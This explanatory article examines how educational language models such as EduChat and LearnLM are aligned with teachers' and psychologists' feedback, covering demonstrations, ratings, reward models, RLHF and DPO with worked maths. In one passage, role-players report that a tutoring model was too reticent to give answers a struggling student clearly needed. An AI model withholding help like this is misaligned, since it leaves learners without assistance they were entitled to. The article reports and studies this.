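# Aligning a language model with feedback from psychologists and teachers: who defines good teaching, and what happens when the experts disagree

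## What does it mean to align a language model with teachers and psychologists?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Aligning a model means training it to behave as a stated group of people wants. For a model intended for schools, that group usually consists of teachers, tutors, learning scientists or psychologists. Developers ask these people what a good reply to a learner looks like, then train the model to reply more like that. The developers are trying to pass on pedagogy, meaning the methods of teaching and the views of learning behind them.

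Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, they give it an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, whenever it predicts the text wrongly. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. In fine-tuning, developers repeat the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with the answers they want. Each example makes that kind of answer slightly more likely, and after thousands of them the model responds that way even to requests that weren't in the set. Fine-tuning can also teach facts, but it mostly changes the style of replies, such as how long they are, how warm they are, and whether they open with a question.

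A pupil of about twelve has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14. She writes 2x + 3 = 14, then 2x = 11, then x = 5.5. She has multiplied the x by 2 but forgotten to multiply the 3. She types her working into a chatbot and asks if it is right. The chatbot could reply with a guiding question, such as "Look at the bracket again. What does the 2 in front of it multiply?" It could also give a full solution, explaining that the 2 multiplies both terms, so 2x + 6 = 14, 2x = 8 and x = 4. Both replies are correct, and a model that can write one can write the other. Which one she gets depends on how developers trained the model and on the system instruction, the text that a developer or teacher sets before a conversation to tell the model how to behave.

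### Why a helpful model gives away the answer

A student who asks a language model for help will probably get the solution unless the model has special training or instructions. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) examined 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university. The system instruction was a single line telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. The researchers used a model to sort the replies by how much of the work each one did for the student. Full solutions made up 55.2% of replies and detailed explanations 40.3%, while only 2.0% prompted students to think for themselves and 0.3% gave hints. When the researchers checked the sorting against 300 replies they had labelled by hand, the most common mistake was labelling a full solution as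 an explanation, so the true share of full solutions is, if anything, higher than 55.2%.

These were programming assignments, and many of the students had just asked the model to write something. But models respond in much the same way to younger children asking about science. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used 10,512 questions from a Chinese service for primary-school pupils and found that every untuned model they tested named the key scientific term in its first reply more than 96% of the time. A child who asks why the sky is blue, for example, would be told about Rayleigh scattering before having a chance to think about sunsets. A model with 72 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion.

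The habit is not hard to change. When Wang and colleagues told the small model to teach by the Socratic method, using questions to lead the learner to the answer, it gave away the key term in only 30% of their 30 test conversations. Fine-tuning on 797 sample dialogues then raised the share of conversations in which the child reached the idea without being told it from 30% to 50%. Another language model played the child, and 30 conversations is a small test, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, such a large change from one instruction and a few hundred examples suggests that the models could already guide a learner but had not been instructed or trained to.

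*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) attributes this to training for general-purpose helpfulness, as does *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert-level writing tasks. Developers of general chatbots favour replies that serve the user immediately. An accountant who asks for a formula wants the formula. A pupil may send the same message without mentioning that her teacher set the exercise so that she could do the next one alone.

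The full solution is not necessarily bad teaching. Lee and colleagues frame their study with what the education researchers Koedinger and Aleven call the assistance dilemma: a learner given too little help gets stuck, and one given too much does not do the thinking herself. The study's exam data do not show how much help is best. The amount of help students had received added almost nothing to predictions of their exam scores, but nearly every reply was at the generous end of the scale, so there was little variation to learn from. Choosing between the guiding question and the worked solution is therefore a matter of judgement, which is why developers turn to people who teach.

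### Demonstrations, ratings and preference comparisons

Suppose a developer shows the bracket mistake to a teacher. The teacher can give a demonstration by writing the reply they would give, or by correcting a draft, and the model then learns to imitate it. The teacher can instead rate a reply, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with levels. Or the teacher can make a preference comparison by choosing the better reply between the guiding question and the full solution.

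Demonstrations take the most work to produce and carry the most detail. In MathDial, one of the collections that Petukhova and colleagues used, human teachers wrote to simulated students who had made common mathematical errors. Each teacher's turn becomes a training example for the model to imitate, so 2,861 conversations yielded 18,609 examples. The model learns whatever is in those turns, including the habits of the teachers who wrote them.

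Ratings and comparisons are quicker to give, but they don't specify what the model should write. Developers commonly use them to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the human judgement and can score any answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Cultivating Helpful, Personalized, and Creative AI Tutors* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 8,000 questions with answers and had each answer scored from 0 to 2 for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. A hundred experts did the human scoring, and hidden test items were used to check each expert's reliability. The team trained one reward model on the experts' scores and, for comparison, another on scores from language models. The model trained on the experts' scores matched the reference scores less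 often (62% of the time on helpfulness, against 79% for the other). The researchers suspect that the experts applied the standards inconsistently or subjectively. They may be right, but the same gap would appear if the experts held different, defensible views of what helps a pupil. Machine scores could also be easier to predict without being any closer to good teaching.

Preference comparisons, for their part, need not contain anyone's preference. Petukhova and colleagues trained on 29,390 pairs of replies to wrong solutions of maths problems, and no teacher chose between them. Even the wrong solutions came from language models, standing in for pupils. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each mistake, and an older model, GPT-4.1, then spoiled it in one of five ways:

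- introducing a factual error
- failing to point out that there was a mistake
- missing the misconception behind it
- giving away the final answer
- wording the reply confusingly

The training treated the spoiled version as the worse one. For the bracket mistake, it would rank the guiding question above a reply ending in x = 4, because the researchers had written that rule into the prompt. When they read a sample, they found that many of the "confusing" versions were harmless paraphrases, and they halved the weight of those pairs. This is a reasonable way to build a tutor cheaply, but it also means that a developer can call a model pedagogically aligned when no working teacher has judged a single reply. It is therefore worth asking whose judgement the training used, and in what form.

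### EduChat

*EduChat* (Dan, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese-language chatbot for teachers, students and parents. A team led from East China Normal University in Shanghai built it on Meta's LLaMA-13B model. They write that they fine-tuned it "by aligning with the feedbacks from psychology experts and frontline teachers". Frontline teachers are those who currently teach pupils, as opposed to researchers or former teachers.

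The training had two stages. In the first, the team continued pre-training on school textbooks, banks of middle- and high-school exam questions, more than 70,000 Chinese poems and 60 psychology books. They added some 4 million general instructions with answers, from public collections. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 500,000 instructions of their own, covering four functions. People had a hand in the data for all four:

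| Function | Where the examples came from | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Existing question sets, which ChatGPT scored for quality; ChatGPT also judged whether web search results were useful and wrote the answers | The team checked the data by hand |
| Essay assessment | Pupils' essays with ChatGPT's comments on content, expression and overall quality | "Pedagogical experts" edited the comments |
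| Socratic teaching | Generated dialogues full of counter-questions and challenges | Unnamed people checked accuracy, fluency and the progression from easy questions to harder ones |
| Emotional support | An English dataset in Chinese translation, simulated conversations based on it, and real Chinese counselling records | Unnamed people reviewed and cleaned the translation |

EduChat's expert feedback consisted of corrected demonstrations. Dan and colleagues mention RLHF once, in their introduction, as a technique behind other models, and describe no ratings, preference comparisons or reward model of their own. "Aligning with feedback" here means that people cleaned a training set and the team then fine-tuned on it in the ordinary way.

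Having experts edit ChatGPT's comments is reasonable, but it narrows what they can contribute. An editor who receives a comment on an essay will fix its mistakes. A teacher starting from the essay alone might have ignored the paragraphing and asked the child one question about the ending. The model trained on the edited comments also still makes mistakes. In one sample from the paper, EduChat gives a child's composition about fireflies 7 out of 8 for content and 8 out of 8 for expression, and usefully suggests splitting an overlong paragraph. It then praises the child for keeping closely to the topic and, in the next sentence, advises paying more attention to keeping to the topic.

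The sample of Socratic teaching is more revealing. A student asks how to find the sum of the first n terms of an arithmetic sequence. EduChat's first two replies ask whether the student wants the formula or help applying it, and whether the student knows what an arithmetic sequence is. The student does not. EduChat then defines the sequence, gives the formulas for the sum and the nth term, and finishes with a worked example that finds the sixth term of a sequence, 13, but never calculates a sum. The student thanks EduChat without having worked anything out. Some teachers would defend this, since questions alone cannot lead a student to the formula if the student lacks the definition. Others would say that the dialogue stopped being Socratic at the third reply. Dan and colleagues do not report any discussion among EduChat's own experts about when teaching stops being Socratic.

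The model's emotional support is based on rational emotive behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Albert Ellis developed. In its ABC model, an activating event (A) leads to an emotional consequence (C) through the person's beliefs about the event (B), so the counsellor works on the beliefs. The sample conversation does this only briefly, when a student who studies hard without getting better marks is told that the stress may come from excessively high expectations. The rest of the advice is to exercise, listen to music and talk to friends, which is close to the generic advice that Dan and colleagues criticise in other models.

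Users of the demonstration site pick one of these functions from a menu, and the choice sets the system instruction. The pupil with the bracket mistake might well get the guiding question if she picked Socratic teaching and the solution if she picked question answering. So a twelve-year-old may decide how EduChat teaches her, even when she wants to be finished with her homework.

### What the EduChat paper leaves out

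The psychology experts appear in only one sentence, in the introduction, and no step in preparing the data is credited to them. The model did draw on psychology through the 60 books, Ellis's theory and the counselling records, but that aligns it with written sources rather than with psychologists' feedback. We can't tell whether any psychologist looked at EduChat's replies and judged which were good.

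There is slightly more evidence of involvement by teachers than by psychologists, because someone with pedagogical expertise did edit the essay comments. But Dan and colleagues do not give the number of experts, their names or training, the ages and subjects they taught, or the share of the 500,000 instructions that any of them saw. They also do not say whether two experts ever looked at the same item or, if so, how often they agreed and how the team settled conflicts. A reader can tell only that EduChat's idea of good teaching probably came from some experts in or around Shanghai.

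The evaluation does not clarify this either. The only scored test in the paper is C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese across 52 subjects. EduChat scored 40.7, or 49.3 with web search. Chinese-Alpaca-13B, which other developers built on the same LLaMA model, scored 33.3, while ChatGPT scored 54.4 and GPT-4 scored 68.7.

C-Eval measures a model's subject knowledge. If the bracket exercise were a C-Eval question, the model would have to pick x = 4 from four options, and a model that always gives the solution would get the same mark as one that always asks a guiding question. EduChat's seven-point lead over Chinese-Alpaca may not come from the experts, because its pre-training included banks of school exam questions, which help with this kind of test. To isolate the experts' contribution, the team would have needed to train one version on the edited data and another on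 ChatGPT's unedited drafts, then ask teachers or pupils to compare them. They report no such comparison, and their claims about the four functions rest on sample conversations.

### Later EduChat models

The EduChat models have changed since 2023, but their documentation has not kept up. ICALK, the university group that publishes EduChat on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a version from September 2023 that *EduEval* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese education, identifies as Baichuan-13B fine-tuned for educational tasks. In the original paper, Baichuan-13B alone scored 53.6 on C-Eval, well above EduChat with or without web search. Versions built on Alibaba's Qwen1.5, with up to 32 billion parameters, followed in April 2024. About a month after its upload, the largest, *educhat-sft-002-32b-qwen1.5*, had no README, the file in which developers normally describe what they trained a model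 on. The "sft" in the name stands for supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the model was still trained to imitate examples.

ICALK has also published a training dataset with 4.28 million entries. It is about the size of the general instruction collection from the first stage and much larger than the set of 500,000 custom instructions, so it probably doesn't include the part that the experts edited. I found no fuller account of the EduChat experts.

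More is known about a related project. Several members of the EduChat team later built a Socratic tutor for primary-school mathematics, described in *Boosting Large Language Models with Socratic Method for Conversational Mathematics Teaching* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 drafted conversations for 8,935 exam questions. Three experts "good at teaching and math" then revised each conversation, one after another, to correct the remaining errors. During cleaning, the team deleted more than 23% of the conversations and changed more than 18%. If the machine drafts behind EduChat were of similar quality, the unnamed people who checked them had many errors to find.

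When experts edit the data one after another, they remove mistakes efficiently, but their disagreements go unrecorded. If the second expert rewrites a hint that the first approved, the dataset keeps only the new hint, and whoever goes last has the final say on every conversation. Ding and colleagues give no figure for agreement. Three experts also scored the finished tutor's Socratic technique, giving it 7.19 out of 10 against 6.83 for GPT-4. The paper's wording implies that the same three had edited the training data. If so, the result shows that the model had learned its editors' preferences, and other teachers might have scored it differently.

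Two of EduChat's experts might respond differently to the bracket mistake. One might ask the pupil what the 2 multiplies, while the other might show her the working because she has made this mistake before and needs to see it done properly once. The training set will hold only one reply, and nobody outside the project can tell whether the team weighed the other view, overruled it or never heard it. How much that matters depends on how often teachers disagree over such cases and what the training does with the view that isn't chosen. It also depends on whether the pupil learns more algebra from the reply the experts preferred, which researchers have seldom tested. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited the research on tutoring models and found many studies that judge how a model teaches, far fewer that measure what people learn from it, and fewer still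 that check whether people can use what they learned later or on a new problem.

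## How is the experts' judgement collected?

Developers have four main ways to collect a teacher's judgement for training or testing a model. They can ask the teacher to correct a draft, write feedback from scratch, explain how they decide what to say, or judge a finished conversation. These methods differ a lot in what the teacher provides and in which parts of the teacher's judgement are lost.

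### Correcting a draft

EduChat's experts edited comments that ChatGPT had drafted, but the developers published no record of the changes. A better record comes from Tutoria, a platform that teachers in Brazil have used to mark short written answers. The teacher tags a student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a language model drafts feedback based on the tag. The teacher can then send the draft unchanged, edit it or replace it. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,349 drafts with the messages that 117 teachers sent.

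Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) unchanged. The tenth of teachers who edited most changed about two-thirds of their drafts, while slightly under half of all teachers never changed any. Borchers and colleagues say in their discussion that more than half never edited, but by their own count 60 of the 117 teachers edited at least once. A few teachers handled far more drafts than the rest, so their habits affect the total more.

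When teachers edited drafts, they mostly cut text, shortening them from 48 words to 41 on average. They more often edited drafts with explanations and strategies than drafts that simply marked the answer right or wrong. Some edits went further. One teacher replaced a message that began with congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another still told the student that the answer was correct, but replaced the praise with a warning about plagiarism.

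An edited draft is useful to a developer because it pairs the model's version with the one a teacher preferred. But the log doesn't record why the teacher made the change. A teacher who deletes an explanation may want the student to work it out, or may think that students don't read long messages, and a model would need to learn something different in each case.

The unchanged drafts are harder to interpret. As Borchers and colleagues point out, a teacher may accept a draft because of time pressure or because editing is a nuisance. A developer who treated all 1,050 unedited drafts as approved would include an unknown number that teachers accepted for these reasons. For example, if the model drafts a full solution for the pupil who wrote 2(x + 3) as 2x + 3, a teacher who would have asked her a question instead might still accept the draft because nothing in it is wrong.

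### Writing feedback from scratch

Teachers who write from scratch are not influenced by an existing draft. *PERSA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of writing to train small open models to give feedback on computer programs in one professor's style. Its main dataset has 200 items, each with a programming problem, a student's solution and the professor's feedback. The models first learned to imitate the feedback. The team then trained a reward model on preference comparisons that favoured the professor's text, and used it to push the models further towards that style. The professor did not need to compare any texts, because a text counted as the better one if the professor had written it.

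The imitation seems to have worked, perhaps suspiciously well. A classifier that the team had trained to recognise the professor's writing gave the adapted Llama model a score of 96.2%, up from 34.8% before training. On BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, the model scored 95.8 out of 100 against the professor's own feedback. This means it wrote nearly the same sentences as the professor about programs it had never seen. Ranjan and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the data, so copying from the training set shouldn't explain the match. The score may be so high because the professor's comments follow a fairly fixed formula.

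Twelve instructors then compared feedback from the adapted model and an unadapted one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the adapted model's feedback 83.6% of the time and the unadapted model's 1.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. But the unadapted model had only two or three billion parameters and no special training, so the instructors may have liked the greater detail in the adapted model's feedback more than the professor's manner. The team didn't measure whether students fixed their programs or avoided the same bug later, and lists this as future work.

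This approach preserves one person's teaching in detail, including their habits, but leaves out anyone who would have taught differently. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) describes ShiffBot, an experimental assistant that adopted the teaching style of Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University. When Google's education team built a general tutor, the first version of LearnLM, they kept the principles from ShiffBot, such as helping learners find their own answers, but decided against copying Shiffman's personality and style.

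Jurenka and colleagues had teachers write "golden conversations". The team gave them a lesson, a brief sketch of a learner and a list of behaviours to include, and the teachers wrote a dialogue that showed all of them, sometimes starting from AI suggestions. The work was slow, so there were few of these conversations. The team also paid human tutors and learners to talk to each other in a text chat. These chats were more natural but less useful, because the teaching was uneven and they included remarks about the session running out of time. The written dialogues show what teachers believe good teaching looks like, rather than what they do with a real learner. The team gave the golden conversations extra weight when training the final model.

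### Explaining unspoken know-how

A developer could also ask experts to state their method, then put it in the model's instructions. But experienced people often can't explain what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and researchers call the part we can't tell tacit knowledge.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could put experts' judgement into words by studying what they had written. They started from earlier research led by Rose Wang, which had collected 700 snippets of online maths tutoring with pupils in the first five grades. Each snippet ends with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors at length and turned their answers into a three-step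 framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the snippets and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They then compared five kinds of guidance:

- no guidance
- the three-step framework from the interviews
- a list of steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any tutoring
- a list that GPT-4o wrote after reading the snippets
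- a list that GPT-4o wrote after reading the snippets, but with a limit of three steps

In one test, GPT-4o replied to 122 pupils' mistakes using each kind of guidance, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the unrestricted list from the snippets scored highest, 0.25 points above those based on the experts' framework and 0.68 above the experts' own replies. In the other test, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. Those who had the list from the snippets came closest to the experts' scores, 0.52 points ahead of those who had the experts' framework.

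Most of this advantage was in warmth. The list clearly beat the framework on caring in both tests, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either. The list produced warmer replies because it has the tutor begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas encouragement is one of about ten options in the experts' framework. Around 60% of the replies from novices with GPT-4o's list opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Generic tips from two American colleges' teaching pages did about as well as the list overall, although the list was ahead on usefulness. So part of the advice GPT-4o extracted from the experts was advice any tutor could have found online.

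The scoring matters because GPT-4o did all of it, and also wrote the lists and the replies in the first test. The main results held when xAI's Grok did the marking, and when two newer Claude models replaced GPT-4o throughout. They reversed with an older, weaker Claude model, and the experts' framework did better.

Cho and colleagues also had eight people with maths tutoring experience check the scoring. They divided 40 replies into two sets, and six tutors scored each reply. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when raters' scores match perfectly, was 0.81 for one set and 0.77 for the other. These figures look high because they describe the average of six tutors' scores, and averaging partly cancels out individual differences. The Spearman–Brown formula, R / (k − (k − 1)R), gives the reliability of a single tutor, where R is the reliability of the average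 and k is the number of raters. The result is 0.81 / (6 − 5 × 0.81), or about 0.42, for the first set and 0.36 for the second. One tutor's scores would therefore have been an unreliable predictor of the others'. The tutors' average scores ranked the replies much as GPT-4o did overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less so on usefulness (0.54), the criterion closest to learning.

The study's title goes further than this evidence supports. Cho and colleagues had added a sentence to the definition of usefulness that favoured replies that lead pupils to correct themselves over replies that give the answer. The experts had written their replies before that rule existed, and some of them may have given an answer for a good reason. The tests also measure whether a list helps someone who follows it, not whether the experts would recognise their own thinking in it. A teacher might show a child the working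 because she sees that the child is about to give up, and a general list of eight steps won't contain that judgement.

### Judging whole conversations

An expert who reads a whole conversation can judge things that aren't visible in one reply, such as whether the tutor adjusted when its hint failed. Google used this approach in late 2024 to test a newer LearnLM, a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model trained for tutoring. Google's report, *LearnLM* (2024), describes the evaluation.

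The team first asked education companies, schools and Google's own product groups how they wanted to use AI tutors. Team members, two of them with many years in education, then wrote 49 scenarios. Each scenario sets out the subject, the learner's goal and character, an opening message, a plan for the conversation and the system instruction for the tutor. In one, a student's Python program should count the letters in a sentence but gets the totals wrong. The student wants a quick fix, gives minimal answers and shows no working. The tutor's system instruction is to be brief and to guide the student without giving away the code.

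Educators then played the learners. Each went through a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with another model, in random order and without labels. Each conversation had to last at least ten turns, counting both sides, and usually lasted about twice that. A different pool of educators read the transcripts. They answered 29 questions about the tutor in each conversation, then compared the two tutors on five points, including which showed better tutoring. The 29 questions included whether the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly" and whether it "does not withhold information unproductively", and reviewers had to decide for themselves where to draw the line between the two faults.

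The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments, with about three reviewers for each pair of conversations. That is between eight and nine assessments per pair, so the total apparently counts a reviewer's questionnaires on each conversation and on the comparison as separate assessments. The overview of the evaluation lists 186 role-players and 248 reviewers, but the detailed descriptions list 168 and 228. The team doesn't explain the difference, which could be a mistake or reflect people dropping out.

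The reviewers preferred LearnLM to all three rivals, with an average preference strength of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over the original Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages come from ratings on a scale from −3 to +3, where 1 meant that one tutor was slightly better, so they are not margins of victory in a vote. If they are shares of the maximum, as they appear to be, 31% is a little under one point and 11% about a third of a point. All the models compared were current in October 2024 and companies have long since replaced them, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

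The people who had talked to the tutors were less impressed with LearnLM. They also preferred it to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between it and either Claude or Gemini. *LearnLM* gives the same qualifications for both pools, so expertise probably doesn't explain the gap. A tutor that refuses to give an answer may look like a good teacher to someone reading the conversation but seem obstructive to the person who asked. One role-player complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed it, and another found it a bit patronising. In a smaller test with medical topics, nine physicians who teach preferred LearnLM to Gemini, while the 18 medical students who had played the learners had no decisive preference.

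Reviewers judged that the role-players had followed their instructions in 93.2% of transcripts, but an adult who understands algebra can't be confused by a bracket in the way a twelve-year-old is. Jurenka and colleagues gave the reasons for accepting this weakness in the earlier report. Real learners give more valid results, but they are hard to recruit, and it is difficult to justify giving them a tutor that may be bad. Educators judge teaching better than learners do, but they are harder to find.

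Google used these judgements to test LearnLM after training, not to train it. A separate group of raters labelled the data for LearnLM's reward model, marking how well sample replies followed a given system instruction. The report describes how Google selected the educators it says preferred LearnLM, but it gives no qualifications for the raters who shaped the model's behaviour, so they may or may not have been teachers.

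### Who gets recruited, and what it costs

Google wanted people with an advanced degree and at least two years of tutoring experience for both pools in its evaluation. These requirements are typical, and someone can meet them without having taught a class of thirty. Some projects use researchers instead of teachers. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors treat different groups of students equally well, relied on three AI-for-education researchers to label conversations by hand. They refined the scoring rules together in four workshops before scoring independently, which probably made their scores more consistent with each other.

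Studies differ far more in what they pay experts than in the experience they require. *PATS* (2026), a study of tutoring adapted to pupils' personalities, paid four teachers from the United States, India, Switzerland and Italy $80 an hour. One had taught for at most two years and another for more than ten. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) advertised for people who had taught or tutored maths in the United States or Britain, offering $60 for about two hours. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors teach in harmful ways, paid $15 an hour to doctoral students with at least two years of teaching or tutoring, and $5 an hour to undergraduates who checked the subject matter.

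The cheapest option is a crowdsourcing site. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) surveyed 35 people, who received £9 each, through Prolific, a site where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. The first 21 needed "some teaching experience", which could mean a career in a primary school or a few weeks helping at a summer camp.

These rates limit how much expert judgement a project can afford. The undergraduates on *SafeTutors* took about six minutes to check a conversation, at a cost of 50 cents. At the $80 an hour that the *PATS* teachers earned, the same check would cost $8, or $24 if three teachers read every conversation. A thousand conversations would then cost $24,000, not including the work of writing scenarios and playing pupils. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a few judgements from experienced teachers and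 many from people who have taught a little.

### Who is seldom asked

School pupils rarely get to judge the AI tutors meant for them. In Jurenka and colleagues' workshops on what an AI tutor should do, the 60 learners were mainly university students and the 34 educators mainly taught science, technology or maths in British high schools. The team put this down to practical constraints. Adults are easier to recruit and can consent for themselves, but university students, unlike most twelve-year-olds, have usually chosen the subject they study.

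Research on what people think of AI in the classroom has a similar gap. In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?*, Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues (2025) examined 38 such studies. Students took part in 82% of them and teachers in 32%, while parents and school administrators took part in none. Most of the students were at university. None of the studies was used to develop a model, but a developer might consult them to learn what families want. Students' views were mostly favourable and teachers' more often negative, so asking only one of the two groups would give a misleading picture. Fuligni and colleagues then held discussion groups with 24 parents.

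Research on AI tools for young children rarely involves teachers. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI tools for learning at home, found 29 studies that dealt with children aged five to eight and 13 that dealt with three- and four-year-olds. Parents were closely involved in this research, but only four of the studies in the review included other people from education, such as classroom teachers or homeschooling networks. Only one of those four included people who work on individualised education programmes, the plans that American schools draw up for pupils with disabilities. A reception teacher or a dyslexia specialist might object to things that a maths tutor with a doctorate would miss, such as the assumption that the child can read the AI tutor's reply.

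## How does expert feedback become a training signal?

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. Anything a teacher writes or chooses affects the model only through the loss. Methods differ in how they turn a teacher's judgement into a loss, and in how much of the loss comes from a person.

### Imitating a demonstration

Suppose the pupil who turned 2(x + 3) into 2x + 3 gets this reply from a teacher: "Look at the bracket again. What does the 2 in front of it multiply?" To train on this demonstration, the developer gives the model the pupil's message and computes the probability the model assigns to each word of the teacher's reply, given the words before it. The loss for a word is −log p, where p is that probability and log is the natural logarithm. A word with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. Training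 changes the model's parameters so that the teacher's words become more likely.

The loss weights every word equally, so reproducing "Look at the" counts as much as asking a question. It also has no term for replies the teacher didn't write, so the full solution ending in x = 4 becomes less likely only because another reply becomes more likely.

The results of imitation depend heavily on who wrote the demonstrations. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the human tutors' turns in MathDial, then had GPT-4o score its replies from 1 to 10 against a teaching rubric. Imitating the tutors lowered the model's score from 7.20 to 4.73, although the tutors scored 6.97. Fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's replies instead raised its score to 8.93. Many of the tutors' messages were short and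 told the student to try again without giving a hint, and a few were irritable. Petukhova and colleagues call these tutors teachers, but Scarlatos and colleagues call them crowd workers, which may partly explain the messages. However, GPT-4o was also scoring imitations of its own writing, and the tutors had never seen the rubric.

People wrote every tutor turn in MathDial, but the loss is calculated the same way for replies generated by GPT-4o. A developer can therefore replace teachers with a model at this stage without changing anything else.

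### Turning a choice into a reward

Now suppose the teacher compares two replies and prefers the guiding question (A) to the full solution (B). A reward model gives each reply a number, its reward r. Developers usually connect rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

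The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the guiding question a score of 1.2 and the full solution a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the guiding question is σ(0.8), or 0.69.

The loss for the pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The teacher chose the guiding question, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the teacher chosen the full solution, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training would have changed the rewards more. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of reply that people chose.

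The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same prediction and loss as any other pair 0.8 apart, so the rewards can't show whether both replies were good or both were bad. The formula also places all replies on a single scale of quality. If teachers disagree about which reply is better, the reward model can represent that only as a smaller difference between the rewards.

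### Training the tutor on the reward

The next step in RLHF is to train the tutor to earn high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average, over prompts x and the tutor's replies y, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tutor being trained gives reply y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The second term penalizes the tutor for drifting from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, so without the penalty the tutor could move towards strange replies that happen to score well. It could also give the same high-scoring reply every time.

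The value of β can matter as much as the teacher's preference. Suppose the tutor has only two possible replies to the bracket mistake, and the starting model asks the guiding question 10% of the time and gives the solution 90% of the time. The best tutor under this objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a reward of 1.2 for the question, 0.4 for the solution and a β of 1, it asks the guiding question 20% of the time. With a β of 0.3 the share is 62%, and with a β of 0.1 it is over 99%. The same teacher's judgement can therefore produce a tutor that usually gives the answer or one that almost never does, depending on β, which developers choose by experiment without involving teachers.

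People are less directly involved at each stage of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers from models to about 33,000. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on the rankings, rather than the contractors, scored the answers.

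The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Likewise, a tutor trained this way on teachers' feedback is aligned mostly with the stated preferences of those teachers and the researchers.

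### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO) to avoid training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, which is complicated and often unstable. They started from the formula for the best tutor under the RLHF objective and rearranged it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

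Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

A is again the reply the teacher chose. The loss now contains only probabilities that the language models can calculate, so the developer can train the tutor directly on the pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

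At the start of training, the tutor and the starting model are identical, so both ratios are 1, the predicted preference is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Training then raises the probability of the guiding question relative to the full solution. For the loss to fall to the earlier value of 0.37, the odds of the guiding question against the solution must rise by a factor of 2.2 if β is 1, or nearly 3,000 if β is 0.1. These are the same changes as in the RLHF example, from 10% to 20% and from 10% to over 99%.

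DPO makes larger changes for pairs that the tutor currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, their model's writing could break down completely.

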